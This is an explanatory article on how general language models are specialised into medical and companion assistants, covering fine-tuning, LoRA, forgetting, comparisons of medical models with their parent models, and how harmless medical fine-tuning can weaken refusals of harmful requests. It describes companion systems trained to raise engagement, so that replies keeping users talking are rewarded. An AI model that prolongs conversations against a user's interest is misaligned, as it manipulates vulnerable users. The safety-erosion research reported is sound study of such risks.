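# Why specialised AI assistants behave differently from general ones, and how to judge them in medical and companion use

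## How a general model becomes a specialised assistant

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It writes an answer by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and then normally leaves fixed while people use the product. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that their makers trained and offer for almost any task. A specialised assistant is a product offered for one domain or use, such as answering doctors' questions or keeping a lonely person company.

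Many specialised assistants start from the same kind of model as general ones, and some run on the same model. Their behaviour differs because of what the company then does with the model and because of the deployment purpose, meaning what the product is for, who is supposed to use it, and which measure its maker tries to raise.

### How developers make a general assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run an enormous collection of text through the model and, at every word, adjust its weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely. The model learns most of what it will ever know about medicine, law or cookery at this stage. But a model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

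In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. The model learns the form of a helpful reply, including its length and tone, and which requests it should decline.

Then comes preference training. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, or how they will react, and expresses the prediction as a score. In the usual set-up the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers relate to people's choices like this:

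P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly between them, and if A leads by two points, about 88% of raters should pick A. The developer then has the main model write answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the main model's weights to favour answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model learns to do more of whatever the raters liked, including agreeing with them if they liked that.

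These later stages of training can greatly improve a model. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind credits a new recipe for the training after pretraining with large gains in mathematics, chat and instruction-following in Gemma 3, its family of small open models. With that recipe, the chat version with 4 billion weights became competitive with the previous generation's 27-billion-weight chat version.

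### Where a company can step in

A company that wants a medical tool or a companion can adapt a general model in six ways, only three of which change the model's weights.

| Place | What the company changes | Weights change? | What a user may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Adds more next-word training, now on domain text such as medical papers | Yes | Surer handling of domain facts and terms, sometimes weaker results elsewhere |
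| Supervised fine-tuning | Supplies its own example answers | Yes | Another format, length or tone, and other habits of declining |
| Preference training | Chooses the score that training raises | Yes | A steady lean over many conversations, hard to spot in one |
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions that come before the user's messages | No | A persona, an assumed audience, topics that are off limits |
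| Retrieval | Picks a document collection to search before each answer | No | Citations, newer facts, gaps where the collection has gaps |
| Filters | Puts separate checks on what goes in and what comes out | No | Fixed refusals or a standard message in place of an answer |

Few makers document the weight-changing routes in full. Google did so for MedGemma, a pair of open medical models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a version with 4 billion weights that takes text and images, and one with 27 billion that takes only text. The developers made each from the Gemma 3 model of the same size, its parent model. The parent is the right baseline for measuring what specialisation changed, because any other model would also differ in unrelated ways.

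For the 4-billion-parameter version, the researchers first retrained the component that turns pictures into numbers, using more than 33 million medical images with matching text. Nearly all of these images were small patches of tissue slides. They gave the medical data only 2% of the weight in the training mix and kept the original general images to preserve the component's existing abilities. They then continued pretraining the language model, with medical images and their text making up 10% of the mix. They added no medical text without images at this stage because they judged that Gemma 3's original training data was already broad and large.

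The medical text came last, through distillation, which means training a smaller model to match the outputs of a larger one. A large teacher model answered questions from medical exam collections and consumer health sets, plus about 200,000 questions it had generated itself, and MedGemma learned from its answers. A round of reinforcement learning followed, in which the model produced answers and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

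The text-only 27-billion-parameter version went through only the stages after pretraining, so it was not trained on an extra library of medical texts. It became specialised by training on exam-style questions and learning how a larger model answers them.

The weight changes can have large effects. Gemma 3 4B got 14.4% right when grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs on a five-step scale, which is worse than picking a grade at random. MedGemma 4B got 64.9% right. It had trained on other photographs from the same collection, so some of the gain comes from familiarity with that collection, and the gain is likely to be smaller in a clinic with different cameras and patients.

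To generate chest X-ray reports, the MedGemma researchers used a version of the model from before the final training stages, because it kept closer to the style of the hospital reports it had trained on. The finished version had moved back towards the general Gemma 3 style. A model's ability to detect findings in an X-ray and its style of reporting them come partly from different training stages, and one can change without the other.

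A company's own purpose shapes a model most directly through preference training. The company can use the method described above but train the reward model to predict a different measure, such as doctors' ratings of accuracy or the chance that a user sends another message. Training then adjusts the assistant's weights to raise the predicted score. Companion services are the obvious place to look for this, since a friendly conversation has no correct answer and the company has to choose something else to measure. Meta, for instance, has trained companion characters for its social apps with user engagement as one of the targets.

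A system prompt is far cheaper because it is plain text that the company can rewrite in an afternoon. The user normally never sees it, but it can affect how well the model performs. While testing MedGemma against general models, Google's researchers found that a line such as "You are a helpful medical assistant" could raise the general models' scores, so they included such lines in those models' prompts. A vendor that omits them from its comparison will exaggerate its own product's advantage.

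In retrieval, the system turns the question into a search, finds passages in a chosen collection, adds them to the model's input alongside the question, and has the model write an answer from them. One commercial example is UpToDate Expert AI from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, a reference work that physicians write and edit for other clinicians. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes several language models, more than 30 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a step of the work), and over 250 pieces of clinical logic and instructions that shape the system before it generates anything. The system breaks a question into parts, identifies the UpToDate content it needs, assesses relevance, and writes a reply from that content alone. According to the product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, the clinician gets the answer with its assumptions, the reasoning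 steps, and links to the UpToDate topics.

Company executives go further, claiming in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* that closing the tool off from the wider web eliminates hallucination, the confident statement of things that are false. That does not follow, because retrieval controls which documents reach the model, but the weights still carry what it learned in pretraining. The model can misread a passage, join two that do not belong together, or fill a gap in the collection with something it recalls imperfectly from the web. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, make the more modest claim, which seems right, that retrieval can reduce hallucination and leave a trail of sources to check.

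Filters run outside the main model. A small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block it or replace it with standard text. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, may have one. In their review *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) of the University of Toronto found that when a user asks for a poem about medicine, the service shows a pop-up saying the question is outside its scope. The fixed wording suggests a filter, but an instruction in the system prompt could produce much the same result, and a user has no good way to tell which was used.

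### "Specialised" is a claim about a product

A company can call its assistant "specialised" whichever of the six places it used. At one extreme are models like GatorTronGPT, which its developers trained from scratch on 82 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of clinical text, according to Wang and colleagues. At the other is a general model with a prompt and a document search. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that many hospitals are rolling out chatbot copilots for physicians built on general-purpose models.

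OpenEvidence is harder to classify. In public, the company emphasises specialised training, which changes a model's weights. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, an early paper by its scientists, argued that fairly small models trained for clinical text can substantially outperform larger general ones. The founder, Daniel Nadler, was still making that case for models trained on peer-reviewed literature in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

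It is less clear how OpenEvidence uses the journals it licenses. When OpenEvidence (2025) announced its agreement with the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, it wrote that the journal's content would "inform answers". The trade publication Medical Economics reported this under the headline *Clinical AI platform to be trained on 30 years of NEJM archives*. The two descriptions differ, because training on an article changes the model's weights and leaves no pointer back to the article, whereas retrieving it leaves the weights unchanged and lets the system cite it. Martyniuk and McNeil note that Nadler has since confirmed training on the journal's full text. They could not establish whether the company also trains on the other content it licenses, which includes the JAMA Network, Wiley and Cochrane.

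In September 2026, OpenEvidence and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a version for clinicians in about 100 countries, most of them poor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide* says that Anthropic's technology provides the back end and OpenEvidence tailors the system to each region, but it doesn't name a particular model. TechTarget describes one of OpenEvidence's own models, Osler, as the new default, with answers in under five seconds, and another, Sackett, as giving more extensive answers. Neither the names nor these descriptions show what the models were built from.

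OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are still specialised products. OpenEvidence is for clinicians, cites medical sources and declines requests for poems, whatever model it uses. UpToDate Expert AI answers from one curated reference work. But a specialised product doesn't have to contain a specialised model. Wolters Kluwer does not name the language models in UpToDate Expert AI or say whether it retrained any, so the public information is consistent with the product using only general models.

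A model can also be specialised before anyone has made it into a product for hospital use. MedGemma's weights have been retrained for medicine, but *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025), a paper on extracting medication details from health records, lists the model's intended use as research and development and describes it as "not clinical-grade".

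Retraining is not a sign of quality either. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models, once large enough, often outperform smaller bespoke ones, though OpenEvidence fiercely disputes the study that prompted the remark. It is still useful to know how a product was specialised, because the method affects where it is weak and how it can change. A product that depends on retrieval will be weakest on topics its collection barely covers. One that depends on a system prompt can change overnight, and one that runs on another company's model changes when that company updates the model. If the vendor doesn't name the underlying model, outsiders cannot tell what the vendor added.

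### One message, three assistants

The following case is invented, and the replies are guesses at typical behaviour, not outputs of real products. A user writes: "I feel low and have stopped taking my tablets."

A general assistant would probably express concern and ask which tablets. It might warn that stopping some antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, suggest ringing the prescriber or a pharmacist, and ask whether the user has had thoughts of self-harm. The medical facts come from pretraining. The habit of asking about safety comes mostly from fine-tuning on example answers that included it and from preference training in which raters favoured it. A line in the system prompt may also contribute.

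A clinician reference tool given the same words may reply as if a doctor had typed in a patient's complaint. It could state its assumption that the patient is an adult on an antidepressant, then set out the symptoms of antidepressant withdrawal, the risk of relapse and the options for restarting, with references. The tool gets this content through retrieval, and its system prompt leads it to assume that the reader is a doctor. It might never ask whether the person is safe tonight, because it was built for doctors, who would ask that themselves.

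This is a good answer for the right audience. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* summarises a study of 271 million OpenEvidence queries, in which requests for medication information were more common in psychiatry than in other physician specialties. The same answer could be useless or even harmful to a frightened patient who found the tool through a search engine.

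A companion might write that it is sorry, that it is glad the user told it, and that it wants to hear about the day. It may not mention the tablets at all. This could happen because the system prompt describes a caring friend who never lectures, or because the maker's example conversations contain few medical topics. Preference training may also have rewarded replies that keep people talking, and "please ring your pharmacist" tends to end a chat. In any of the three products, a filter might catch the message and show a crisis line instead, so the user would not see how the underlying model would have replied.

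The causes matter because they need different fixes. If the companion skipped the tablets because of its persona, adding one sentence to the system prompt may fix the problem. If the cause is a reward for longer conversations, the same sentence would fix this case, but the companion would still tend to prolong conversations with a user who ought to go to bed or see a friend.

The three replies differ in several ways that are easy to confuse. One is knowledge, such as whether the system can state that some tablets are dangerous to stop abruptly, or that stopping thyroid tablets may make a person feel low. Another is style, since the companion's warmth and the reference tool's citations make an answer more persuasive but not more correct. A third is refusal, since a product that declines to discuss doses may be built on a model that could state them accurately.

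The remaining feature is the objective, the outcome the maker trained or instructed the system to pursue. It is mostly hidden, whereas users can check knowledge against a textbook and see style and refusals on the page. A single kind reply to the message about the tablets could come from a system trained to help the user get well or from one trained to get the user to come back tomorrow. Telling the two apart takes many conversations, including some in which the user would be better off leaving.

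## What training on medical data adds and what it costs

Companies train models on medical data mainly to improve the models' knowledge of medicine. The same training also changes how the models write and when they decline requests, and it can unintentionally damage other abilities. All of these effects follow from the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### What example answers teach

For a prompt x and a target answer made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

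L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the next word of the target, given the prompt and the words before it. A target word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the words the model gave the lowest probability affect the weights most. Usually only the words in the answer count towards the loss. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google's researchers left the image and the prompt out of the loss when they fine-tuned MedGemma for particular imaging tasks.

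This sum does not distinguish medical facts from phrasing. If a company writes 5,000 example answers, and nearly all are about 80 words long, open with a firm "Yes" or "No" and never ask the user a question, the model learns those habits along with the pharmacology. It may well learn the habits faster, since they recur in nearly every example, while a given drug interaction may appear only once.

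Declining works the same way. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so when training raises the probability of a direct answer, it lowers the probability of other openings, including "I can't tell from this". A collection in which no answer ever declines therefore teaches the model not to decline, although nobody wrote such a rule. (What this can do to refusals of dangerous requests is a matter for the next section.)

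The habits a model learns in training can help or hinder it. Google's researchers considered supervised fine-tuning strictly necessary for chest X-ray reports, because the model had to learn an unwritten reporting style from the radiologists' own texts. But in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) at first got incomprehensible output from three early medical models. Those models had been trained with a fixed system prompt, so the researchers moved the case description to the very end of the prompt to give them a fair chance.

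The loss also treats every target as certain, so training pushes the model to state a fact it had no basis for as confidently as any other. The model may learn to sound confident more readily than it learns the fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning a model on short factual questions and varying how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than ones it could already produce, and as it learned more new facts, it hallucinated more about things it had previously got right. Stopping the training early reduced this effect.

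That was one controlled experiment on a model that is now old, and developers have since found gentler training methods. One is distillation, in which a model learns from a larger teacher model, and MedGemma was trained this way. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes training the current version on 256 samples from the teacher's probabilities at each position instead of a single correct word. If the teacher gives a word a 60% probability, the student learns to give it about 60% too. This should help limit overconfidence, but only as far as the teacher's probabilities match how often it is right.

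### LoRA, the cheap way to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. That takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for each weight it changes. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this cost. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices, that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

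W′ = W + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, but the developer trains only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original count. The 8 is the rank, so the correction can change the output in only eight independent directions out of 4,096. Eight is often enough for a new tone or answer format but may be too few for a large body of new material.

The company can store such an adapter as a small file and remove it later to restore the original model exactly. But while the adapter is attached, the model's behaviour can change on any question, including those unrelated to medicine.

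In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. At the usual low ranks, LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on the new subject but preserved more of the model's ability outside it. However, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reported that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on data sets of the size companies typically use for this stage, provided that the developer attaches adapters to all the layers and sets the learning rate properly. It falls behind when there is more to learn than the adapter can hold. LoRA therefore probably works as well as full fine-tuning for setting a model's tone, but a vendor that claims to have taught a model a medical library through a rank-8 adapter should have test results to support the claim.

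### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for medicine, arithmetic and writing letters. If a developer trains it only on medical examples, changes that improve its medical answers can also make its arithmetic worse, because the loss measures only performance on the medical examples. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though the decline is often modest.

Developers usually protect general ability by keeping general data in the training mix, as Google did for MedGemma. Any harm to general ability then raises the training loss, and training corrects it. MedGemma still lost some general ability. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, the 4-billion-weight version scored 39.1%, against 43.6% for its parent model, and the 27-billion-weight version scored 60.2%, against 67.5%. On two other general tests, both versions stayed within 1.5 points of their parent models.

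Google's researchers describe these decreases as minor, but the larger model's error rate on MMLU Pro rose from 32.5% to 39.8%, which is over a fifth more mistakes. Some of the gap could come from a difference in test set-up, since Google took the parent models' scores from an earlier publication. If the loss is real, continued pretraining can't be the only cause, because the 27-billion-weight version skipped that stage. Dorfner and colleagues had suspected that continued pretraining was to blame, because they saw smaller losses in medical models that went through supervised fine-tuning alone, but they warned that their data could not settle the question.

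Medical training can also make a model forget skills used in medicine, even as its exam scores improve, so those skills need to be tested directly. In one of Google's later tests, a model reads an image of a laboratory report and puts the test names, results and units into a structured file. On three of four collections, the first MedGemma with 4 billion weights scored lower than its general parent, with 78 against 84, 50 against 61, and 25 against 41. The larger MedGemma scored 5 on one set of synthetic American reports, where its parent scored 52. Google then added about 8,250 laboratory reports to the training data for MedGemma 1.5, and the small model's scores on the same three collections rose to 91, 71 and 64.

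The training method matters as well as the data. Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task. Google's team found that reinforcement learning generalised better for tasks with images and used it for all of MedGemma's later-stage image training.

### Medical models against their parents

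For years, the evidence on whether medical training improves medical answers was poor, because developers compared their medical models with unrelated ones or gave every model a prompt that suited their own.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models, and two that also accept images, with their parents, the general models they were built from. For every model and every test, they tried 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of worked examples and kept whichever did best on separate practice questions, so each parent was tested with a prompt that suited it. They then redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times to estimate how much each difference depended on chance, and counted a win only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

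With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat the general models they were built from in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. One of them, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, lost 92.3% of its comparisons. Only BioMistral-7B won more comparisons than it lost both with and without worked examples, and it was a weak model in absolute terms.

The researchers also showed how a developer acting in good faith can reach the opposite result. Without worked examples, the medical language models won 9.4% of fair comparisons. The win rate rose to 70.5% for the same models and questions when the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model, used that prompt for the parent model too, and didn't account for differences that could be due to chance.

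Their explanation is that most of these medical models were trained on PubMed, the public database of biomedical papers, and that the general models had probably been trained on much of it already. This is plausible, and even more so for today's general models. However, the study covered only questions with fixed answers, and exam questions are very different from clinical work.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) went on to test ten medical language models, this time including questions about real clinical notes. The medical models did even worse on these questions, winning 26.7% of comparisons and losing 56.7% with three worked examples. Clinical notes are full of jargon, abbreviations and broken grammar, and look little like journal articles. The researchers also tested the common defence that medical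 pretraining gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on each task, the medical models led by an average of 1.6% on knowledge questions and showed no significant improvement on notes.

Dorfner and colleagues found a similar pattern on case challenges from medical journals. On cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%, while the 70-billion-weight versions both scored about 74%. Part of the gap between the smaller models may come from Meta's instruction training, because Jeong and colleagues list OpenBioLLM-8B's parent as the plain Llama-3-8B, which lacks it. BioMistral beat its original parent in the other study but lost badly to a later version of that parent in Dorfner and colleagues' tests, so comparing a medical model with even the next version of its parent can reverse the result.

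One of Dorfner's tests measures whether a model notices when a long patient record does not contain the answer to a question, which it must do to know when to decline. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 91.7, while OpenBioLLM-70B, which is derived from it, scored 62.9. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed their training data, so nobody outside can confirm the cause, but one would expect this result from training examples that always give an answer.

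#### What changed with MedGemma

All those medical models date from 2023 and 2024. MedGemma is better evidence for medical training, and because Google also published scores for the parent models, we can see where the gains are. The table compares the first MedGemma with its parent, both with 4 billion weights. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 50.7 | 64.4 |
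| Expert-level questions, none used in training (MedXpertQA, text) | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Skin conditions from photographs, four choices | 52.5 | 71.8 |
| Tissue samples under the microscope | 37.1 | 69.8 |
| Chest X-rays from a collection not used in training (CXR14) | 32.0 | 50.1 |
| Laboratory reports turned into structured data, one collection | 61 | 50 |
| General academic subjects (MMLU Pro) | 43.6 | 39.1 |

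The exam results call for caution. MedGemma gained almost 14 points on MedQA after training on thousands of other questions from that collection, but only 2.6 points on MedXpertQA, which was not in its training data. The larger MedGemma did better on MedXpertQA, scoring 25.7% against its parent's 15.7%, so there is some real improvement in text as well. Its MedQA score of 87.7% against 74.9% is harder to interpret, because Google let MedGemma use extra computation when answering and lists none for the parent. Google's researchers also optimised MedGemma's prompts by hand, and in the main results they did not test whether differences could be due to chance. By the standard of Jeong and colleagues, these results are promising but still need to be confirmed in a fair comparison.

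The image gains are much stronger evidence that medical training helps. On two chest X-ray collections not used in training, MedGemma 4B scored 15.5 and 18.1 points higher than the general Gemma 3 4B on F1, a measure that is high only when a model finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. Using a larger general model did not help, as the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 scored slightly lower than the 4B version on both collections. General pretraining includes a lot of medical text but evidently far fewer well-labelled scans.

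*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss study, provides independent support. Ten models answered 63 open questions about HIV five times each, with the same system prompt. GPT-4o, a general model, marked the answers from 0 to 5 against references that experts had validated. MedGemma-27B scored 4.38 for knowledge and 3.87 for reasoning, while the general model it was built from scored 3.94 and 3.51. Two other medical models, each with 70 billion weights, scored 3.9 for knowledge, below a general Llama model of the same size. Four clinicians checked a sample of the marks and broadly agreed with GPT-4o's ranking of answers, although GPT-4o's safety marks were over a point higher than theirs. Many of the questions came from American exam material that may have been in the models' training data, but MedGemma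 and the model it was built from probably shared at least part of that advantage.

Prompting can still change whether the general or the medical model scores higher. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints scores from an earlier project in which models had to infer where in the brain a seizure began from a description of it. Llama3-70B, the general model, led OpenBioLLM-70B, the medical one, by 50.1 to 46.6 when the prompt included a few worked examples. OpenBioLLM led by 52.2 to 49.2 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. A vendor could therefore truthfully publish either result. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ray and colleagues, who again found little benefit from medical fine-tuning once the general model had comparable prompting.

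These results suggest that training a good general model on public medical text improves it only a little, or moderately if the developer takes as much care as Google did. Training on medical images can improve it a lot.

### A larger general model is a different comparison

On the US exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model from Google, scored 92.6% and MedGemma 4B 64.4%. It would be easy to conclude that medical training is useless. But the gap of −28.2 points has two parts:

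(MedGemma 4B − Gemma 3 4B) + (Gemma 3 4B − Gemini 2.5 Pro) = 13.7 + (−41.9) = −28.2

The total performance gap between a small, specialised open model and a very large general one combines the effect of specialisation with the effects of every other difference between them, including size, the amount and date of the general training data, and the computing power used for each answer. The total alone doesn't show how much specialisation contributed. Ignoring the other differences can also make specialisation look more useful than it is, as when a vendor's model beats an outdated general model and the vendor credits its medical data.

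A newer general model can outscore a medical model of similar size on medical exams. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about as large as MedGemma 1.5 and came out roughly half a year after Gemma 3. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives Qwen 76.8% on the US exam questions and MedGemma 69.1%, so half a year of general progress apparently improved exam results more than Google's medical training did. MedGemma still leads on every image classification test, with 70.0% against 41.8% on tissue samples.

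That advantage may not last against the largest models. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded only 27.7% of retinal photographs correctly. In the 2026 report, Gemini 3 Pro graded 63.4% correctly, on a slightly different selection of images, and it beat MedGemma 1.5 on skin conditions by 84.0% to 73.5%. These totals are the right basis for choosing between two products, which a later section covers, but they don't show what the medical data contributed.

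### When private data is worth having

The disappointing results above mostly concern training on public text, which every large developer can collect. They may not apply to a hospital's own records, because no general model has been trained on them and they contain local abbreviations, form layouts and reporting habits that appear nowhere on the web.

Training on such material can produce large gains when the format is unfamiliar to the model. In one demonstration, Google's researchers fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on a public collection of labelled tissue images it had not seen, and its score rose from 32.8 to 94.5. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on 335,825 whole tissue slides with their pathology reports, and its score for writing the final diagnosis rose from 2.2 to 49.4, while the best general model in the comparison scored 13.9. This diagnosis-writing score measures overlap with the wording of the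 original report, and the test slides came from the same private collection as the training slides, so a model can raise its score by matching the house style as well as by getting the diagnosis right. That may suit a hospital that wants drafts in its own style.

The effect is similar for patient records. On Google's test of questions about simulated patient histories, MedGemma 27B answered 86.3% correctly, only slightly more than its parent model's 84.2%. Reinforcement learning on the histories of just 42 simulated patients raised its score to 93.6%, cutting errors by about half. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.4% without that training, and the simulated histories contained no clinical notes, which are the messiest part of a real record.

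A hospital might choose a small medical model over a bigger one for its lower cost, privacy and stability. Google's researchers put the computing cost of the most expensive model in their comparison at 500 times that of MedGemma 4B, a difference that matters to a hospital that wants to process every report it files. A small open model can also run on the hospital's own machines, even offline, so patient data need not leave the building. Data privacy was the reason Google's researchers did not test OpenAI's o3 on one collection of hospital X-rays. A hospital that holds the weights can also freeze them, so that the model it uses remains the one it validated.

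A model trained on a hospital's own records may memorise fragments of them, so the hospital has to protect the model's weights as well as the records. The model will also learn local mistakes along with local conventions. And it can improve a lot and still perform poorly. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about CT scans, where guessing gets 50%, MedGemma 1.5 scored 61.1% after training on about 283,000 examples from the same network of clinics. Google says the model is not meant for deployment without further clinical fine-tuning.

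### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer who hears that a product was trained on medical data should ask how the product and its parent model scored on the same test. The vendor has to name the exact version of the parent, since BioMistral could beat one release of its parent and lose to another. Both models need prompts tuned with equal effort, the same number of worked examples and the same computing time. If the product also uses retrieval, the parent should get the same documents, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of retrieval.

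The test should use the kind of work the buyer needs done, with material that neither model has trained on. A clinic that wants help with laboratory reports learns little from exam scores, as the first MedGemma showed. The test should also include some general tasks, to check whether medical training has weakened the model's other abilities, and some questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, to check whether the product still indicates that the answer is missing.

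Then the buyer should look at the questions on which the two models differ. Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, the product gets 20 right that the parent missed, and the parent gets 12 right that the product missed. The product is ahead by four percentage points, but a fair coin tossed 32 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five. The buyer should ask for a longer test before paying extra for those four points, and should read the 12 questions that only the parent got right.

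## How fine-tuning for one task can weaken safety behaviour

Developers train general assistants to decline some requests, such as for help poisoning someone, and to answer others with a warning or a suggestion of where to get help. Researchers call this safety behaviour, and they usually measure it by giving a model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. These tests don't measure whether the model tells a well-meaning patient the right dose.

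A company that fine-tunes a general model for medicine can unintentionally weaken the model's safety behaviour, even if every training example is harmless and correct. Exam scores will not show the change, because exam questions never call for a refusal.

### Why caution fades

A model trained only on examples where the request is answered learns not to refuse. A typical medical data set has thousands of ordinary questions about doses and symptoms, but hardly any dangerous requests paired with refusals. If the model starts to refuse less, the training loss doesn't rise, so nothing in training corrects the change.

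In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more likely to give harmful answers. They fine-tuned two models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, and from about 5% to over 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

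A follow-up by Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), helps to explain why a little fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour so much. Safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology goes on to decline, but if the model starts to answer, it usually continues.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without noticeably changing its ordinary answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model opens with a direct answer to an ordinary dosing question 99.9% of the time and with a refusal to a dangerous question 99% of the time. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of a direct opening to the ordinary question by 150. The rate rises to over 99.999%, a change no user would notice. If the odds for the dangerous question increased by the same factor, they would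 go from 1:99 to 150:99, and the model would refuse only about 40% of the time.

In practice, only part of the shift carries over to dangerous requests, presumably more when they resemble the training examples. A question about a lethal dose looks a lot like a question about a safe one, so medical fine-tuning probably weakens refusals of dangerous medical requests more than refusals to write malware.

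Some evidence from inside a model suggests that fine-tuning can weaken caution without removing it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical version of Llama 2. The researchers took the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute while reading a text, and subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a "refusal direction", and pushing the activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Harmful prompts produced roughly a quarter less activity along this direction in the medical version than in the model it was fine-tuned from. The layer the researchers examined was almost unchanged, but it received a weaker signal from earlier layers.

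The loss of caution from fine-tuning can be small. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on medical, legal or financial data and gave each 200 harmful requests. Among the safety-trained models, the share of requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B fine-tuned on medical questions.

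### Medical models and their parents

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test from 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines on topics such as informed consent and end-of-life care. Language models wrote questions that would breach each guideline, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. From these they generated conversations in which the user's requests become harmful step by step. They tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations, and two further models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

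The general model Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, which Intelligent Internet made from it, averaged 4.50. At 32 billion weights, the general model averaged 6.40 and the medical model made from it averaged 4.85.

Both comparisons are useful because the parent model is known. The scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. When people scored 327 of the replies, they differed from the judge models by 1.5 points on average. Most of that error should cancel out over about 7,000 replies per model, and the two judges ranked the 22 models almost identically. But a consistent bias against II-Medical's style of answering could still account for part of the gap. Both pairs also come from one developer, so they cover only one way of training, at two model sizes.

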